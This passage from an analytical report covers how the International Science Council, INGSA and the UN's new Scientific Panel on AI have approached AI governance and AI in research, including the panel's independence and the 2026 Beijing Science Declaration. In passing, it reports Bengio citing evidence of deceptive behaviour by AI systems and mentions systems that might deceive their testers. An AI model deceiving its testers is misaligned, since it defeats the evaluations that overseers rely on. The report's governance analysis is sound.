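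Governments were more closely involved. New Zealand's ambassador to France hosted the launch, with Judith Collins, the country's science and technology minister, as special guest. Gluckman thanked the New Zealand government for a decade of support for the ISC's committee on freedom and responsibility in science, and praised the country's early work on using big data in social policy. He also said that the 2018 report's concepts had become important in the OECD's early digital policy work, a generous assessment given that the OECD summarised the report in a box. Both drafters had advised the New Zealand government. The named consultees included an official in the Singaporean prime minister's office and the UN secretary-general's technology envoy.

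People close to governments wrote the framework, advised on it and helped to promote it, so "independent" is too strong a word for it. However, no government is known to have commissioned or controlled it, and none of this shows that a government changed any of its questions. The reception took place after the text was finished, and a tool for policymakers would be worse if nobody had consulted them.

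### Uptake

The 2023 paper proposed an expert working group, diverse in discipline, geography and demography, to develop the framework further if the response warranted it. ITP's *NZ researchers propose framework to bridge gap between AI principles and governance* (2023) reported the plan. There is no record that the ISC formed the group. The 2024 guide reports strong support for the first edition but does not mention a working group, and it credits the same two drafters.

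There is also no record of a government using the framework, though a ministry could have used the spreadsheet without telling anyone. Wright (2024), in *Kiwi researchers launch global emerging tech framework*, gave a fuller summary than most press reports, but like the others it relied on the drafters' own statements and included no outside assessment. The International Science Council (2025) was still promoting the spreadsheet a year after the launch, in slides for a UN science and technology forum.

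Koi Tū's 2026 commentary, by Lala and colleagues, lists seven existing New Zealand laws, standards and tools but does not mention the ISC framework. Recommending the framework there would have been natural, because Gluckman is a co-author and the commentary deals with a government's own use of AI, one of the framework's seven proposed uses.

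## AI work in international forums, 2024–2026

While Gluckman and Sridhar were revising their checklist, colleagues at the ISC were studying how universities, laboratories and research funders were preparing for AI. That study became the ISC's main work on AI after the guide. It was mostly of use to institutions setting rules for research, such as a university deciding whether a chemist must disclose a model's help with a paper. The checklist was for government decisions about AI in society, such as whether a company may sell a model that can design toxic molecules. Mathieu Denis, who then headed the ISC's Centre for Science Futures, said in the ISC's release on the first edition that the aim was to make sure "AI works for science".

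The two kinds of advice partly overlap. For example, somebody has to be accountable for a model's mistake, whether it happens in a laboratory or a welfare office. But a country could have excellent rules for AI in research without having any for AI in hiring.

### AI in national research systems

In September 2023 the ISC reviewed the literature with Nature Research Intelligence. A keyword search found more than 1,600 documents, from which the reviewers picked the 180 most relevant. They used these to find similar publications and ended with 317 from 2018 to 2023. The ISC drew up a list of 45 issues from these, such as whether funders will start to favour proposals because they use AI, and who is responsible when an AI system fabricates a result. A closed, day-long workshop in Kuala Lumpur followed in October. According to slides for the ISC's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI*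 (2024), the ISC then consulted local experts one by one and wrote the country chapters with them.

The third and final edition of the International Science Council's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2026) covers 26 countries. The council sought out small and medium-sized countries, particularly in the Global South.

| Edition | Countries added |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Australia, Benin, Brazil, Cambodia, Chile, China, India, Malaysia, Mexico, Oman, Uruguay, Uzbekistan |
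| February 2025 | Colombia, Dominican Republic, Pakistan, Palestine, Panama, South Africa |
| February 2026 | Egypt, Fiji, Hungary, Kenya, Namibia, Romania, Rwanda, Singapore |

The main finding is that national AI strategies rarely deal with science in any detail. Few countries have standards for disclosing AI use in research or for checking that others can reproduce the results. Even India, whose strategy the ISC considered relatively advanced, had no such requirements for researchers.

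Computing power is the other big constraint. Singapore has committed more than S$500 million to expanding high-performance computing, while Kenya and Rwanda depend on commercial cloud services. Fiji is too small to build much alone, and the ISC warned that such small states could be shut out unless neighbours pool their computing and data storage. The ISC also wanted countries to keep funding fields in which AI is not central, since funders who prioritise AI could leave good research in those fields short of money.

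People who work in a country's research system wrote most of the chapters. They know whether their national strategy mentions research integrity, but they are less well placed to judge how their own country is doing, and Benin's contributor is a government ministry. The same three people are credited with both the Fiji and Singapore chapters, so not every country gets the same degree of the "insider's vantage point" that the ISC advertises.

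The ISC planned the third edition for June 2025 but published it eight months late, when the 12 original chapters were almost two years old and the literature review was older still. The ISC reasonably told readers to take each chapter as a picture of its own time, but the different dates make comparisons between countries risky. A 2024 chapter on Chile and a 2026 chapter on Hungary, for example, describe different stages of the technology.

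One of the project's original goals was to help countries develop roadmaps for using AI in science. In the final edition, the ISC conceded that it could not give them a clear roadmap because too many questions remained open.

### Three primers

The ISC's early finding that countries' plans barely mentioned sustainability led directly to new work. In the 2024 slides, the ISC reported this finding and promised technical papers on issues that needed clarifying. *AI for Science* (2025), an ISC update for members, scheduled three of these papers for the middle of that year. They came out in the autumn and covered data, environmental impact and types of AI.

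*Types of AI and their use in Science* (Awad, 2025) had two reviewers, Tapiwa Chiwewe and Stefan Harrer, who had also contributed to the South African and Australian chapters of the country study. Both have relevant expertise, but the primer was reviewed only by people already involved in the project. Canada's IDRC funded both the primer and the country study. The International Science Council's *Data and AI for science* (2025) starts with the growing volume of research data and the new formats that devices such as wearables produce. *Data and AI For Science* (Price, 2025), a notice for librarians, lists scientists, research institutions and science policymakers as the intended readers.

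The International Science Council wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the primers and the country study position it as "a reference point" on AI adoption in science. The passage includes no examples of others using these publications, so this is an ambition rather than a result.

### INGSA's smaller part

INGSA has done little on AI. *The Transformation Imperative* (Allen, Mills and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays for the network's conference in Kigali, touches on the subject. Its lead editor, Kristiann Allen, had written the 2018 wellbeing report with Gluckman. In the foreword, the editors expected AI-generated insights to transform science advice and asked, "But with what safeguards?" Rémi Quirion, INGSA's president, called the move to AI-assisted evidence inevitable and wanted a balance of enthusiasm and scepticism.

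They were concerned about the use of AI to prepare advice. An adviser might have a model summarise 300 studies overnight for a minister who must decide in the morning. If the model leaves out the studies that found no effect, the minister gets a confident answer that the evidence does not support, and perhaps nobody notices. INGSA's European chapter raised a related problem with translation in the same volume. Translation tools have improved, but words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" are still hard to translate accurately, and the differences may affect how people judge the advice.

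The network's regional chapters have mostly worked on topics other than AI. INGSA's *News & Events* page, which runs from late 2024 into 2026, has headlines about plastic waste, animal diseases and science advice for cities, but none about AI. The closest item is an interview with Thema Monroe-White, a professor of AI and innovation policy, about how bias in who does research affects science advice. Some of the workshops may well have covered AI even though the headlines don't mention it, but a network with a serious AI programme would probably have advertised it.

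### The UN Scientific Panel on AI

Governments created the most important new body in this field, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that included commitments on AI governance. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 by consensus, establishing both the panel and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

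According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It synthesises existing research and can publish shorter briefs on subjects of its choice. It cannot make rules or prescribe policy.

An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The 19 women and 21 men come from every UN region, with no more than two of any nationality. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

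The panel produced a preliminary report four months later. It covers seven areas, from technical advances and the economy to human rights and child safety, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel identified a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act well but may not have clear evidence until it is too late. In the UN's announcement (United Nations, 2026), Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm.

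### Who asks, who answers and who must listen

The panel is the general kind of assessment body that Gluckman had judged impractical for the ISC. The table compares it with the ISC's checklist and with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known scientific assessment body.

| | ISC checklist | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | The ISC | The panel's members, within a broad UN mandate | Governments, with scientists |
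| Who answers them? | Whoever uses the list, about one technology | The 40 members, about AI in general | Scientists, about the climate |
| Who receives the answers? | Nobody, unless the user shares them | All governments, at the yearly dialogue | Governments, which approve the summary line by line |

Nobody has to act on the answers in any of these cases, but the UN panel, unlike the checklist, has a guaranteed audience. A minister can ignore the panel's report, but other governments would see it happen.

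The checklist is better suited than the panel to a particular decision, such as whether a welfare ministry should use a model to predict which families need help. The panel could summarise how well such models predict need, but its members will not examine the ministry's own records or ask whether families can contest being flagged. The panel is more useful on questions that no ministry can answer alone. For example, few officials could judge whether a system might deceive its testers unless somebody followed the research for them.

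The UN's panel has a General Assembly mandate and UN staff to support it, so its creation does not prove that the ISC could have set one up. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) listed the ISC among possible hosts for a report on advanced AI. They rated it strong on independence and global inclusiveness, mixed on its ability to withstand political and commercial disputes, and uncertain on competence. They noted that its funding often comes project by project, and doubted that it could deal with AI companies from a position of strength. Their doubts make Gluckman's decision look reasonable, though one of the 24 authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had also advised on the checklist.

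### Independence and political legitimacy

Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN run a slow process modelled on the IPCC, in which governments help write the reports and so find them harder to dismiss. Independent scientists would publish a faster annual report on advanced AI outside the UN. This proposal was nearly the opposite of what the UN did. The group warned that a purely scientist-led process inside the UN could dilute the content on risk and still fail to win governments over.

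Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says that the bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, but that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. By his account, the two sides could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left the panel to write its own rules.

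Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Panel members must disclose their interests. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told them that they serve independently of any government, company or institution, including the UN. But by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding them would deprive the panel of knowledge about the newest systems that outsiders lack, but disclosing their conflicts of interest doesn't remove those conflicts.

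The panel has clearly gained speed from its independence. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, and governments arguing over every line of a summary would have been unlikely to finish in four months. Independence may prove a drawback later, if a government that dislikes a finding says it had no part in the work. Oweke thinks the panel can still earn acceptance through transparent procedures, varied perspectives and rigorous review. That seems right, but 40 people who meet mostly online have little time for all three.

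### The ISC's links to the panel

The UN traces the panel to the Global Digital Compact and to an advisory body on AI that Guterres convened in 2023. Its account does not mention the ISC or INGSA, and neither has a documented formal role. Either could have made a submission during the negotiations or encouraged people to apply, which a short official history would probably not mention.

Some of the same people were involved in both the checklist and the panel. The International Science Council consulted both Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, on its checklist. Bengio now co-chairs the panel and Gill coordinates its secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to place the secretariat in Gill's office. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews the findings.

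These contacts are poor evidence that the ISC influenced the panel. Gill and Bengio were advising the ISC, so any influence may have gone from them to the ISC. Bengio had also led the international report on advanced AI that the UK government commissioned in 2023, which gave him a much closer model to draw on.

The ISC may have another opportunity in 2027, when the Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York alongside the UN's science and technology forum. The ISC regularly takes part in that forum and has argued there that scientists should have a continuous role in UN policy instead of being consulted occasionally. The panel gives scientists such a role on AI, but this does not show that governments were following the ISC's advice.

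### The Beijing meeting and declaration

"Responsible AI for global challenges" was one of three themes at the ISC's Beijing meeting in October 2026, at the end of Gluckman's presidency. The other two were science as a global public good and trust in science. More than 1,000 people from 88 countries and regions attended.

*以科学为舟赴美好未来* (代, 2026) reports that Gluckman opened the meeting with a broader concern that the enthusiasm behind the Paris climate agreement and the UN's development goals was fading, and that short-term thinking was crowding out the long term. He had connected AI to trust more directly in the foreword to the ISC's 2025 annual report, where he and Salvatore Aricò wrote that much of what AI generates is presented as knowledge but is opinion without evidence behind it. This is a real danger, but it is too sweeping as a description of AI. Because AI can accurately summarize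 a well-tested finding and human experts can present a hunch as fact, readers need to know whether anyone has checked a claim, whichever source it comes from.

Participants issued the *Beijing Science Declaration* on the evening of 21 October, after a consultation on the draft. 孙 (2026), in *《北京科学宣言》发布*, lists its five measures on AI:

- common norms for using AI in research, adapted to each discipline, so that others can verify and reproduce results and contributors get credit
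- use of AI in research for the public good, without creating new digital divides
- shared rules and ethical principles for AI in producing knowledge, including safety, fairness and accountability
- AI governance based on scientific evidence, with social scientists involved from the start
- wider international cooperation through training and exchange

The first three measures are about science, and they closely match the gaps the ISC found in its country study. The signatories complained that global discussions of AI had largely overlooked its effects on researchers and on knowledge as a public good. Only the fourth measure deals directly with governing AI in society. In it, the signatories call for attention to social, economic, environmental, cultural, psychological and ethical effects as well as technical ones, a range similar to the checklist's. They do not specify who should gather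 the evidence or what a government should do with it.

左, who took part in the consultation and runs an international project office at a Shanghai university, recalled in *《北京科学宣言》——新的开始，新的长征* (2026) that scientists openly asked whether anyone can fully understand the inner workings of large language models. The five measures address this only through a general call for AI to be explainable.

The hosts influenced the declaration's wording. *中外科学界代表发布《北京科学宣言》* (Beijing Youth Daily, 2026) quotes a commitment in the Chinese version to build "a community with a shared future for mankind", a signature phrase of Chinese diplomacy. The AI measures show no comparably obvious Chinese influence. According to 高 and 金, an ISC vice-president, Zhu Yongguan, introduced the declaration at the opening, though he is also a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the co-organisers.

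The declaration represents the views of the scientists, officials and others who took part in the public sessions. They released it the night before the ISC members' meeting began, so it does not have the standing of a members' vote. The organisers intended to pass it to the UN through the ISC and other channels.
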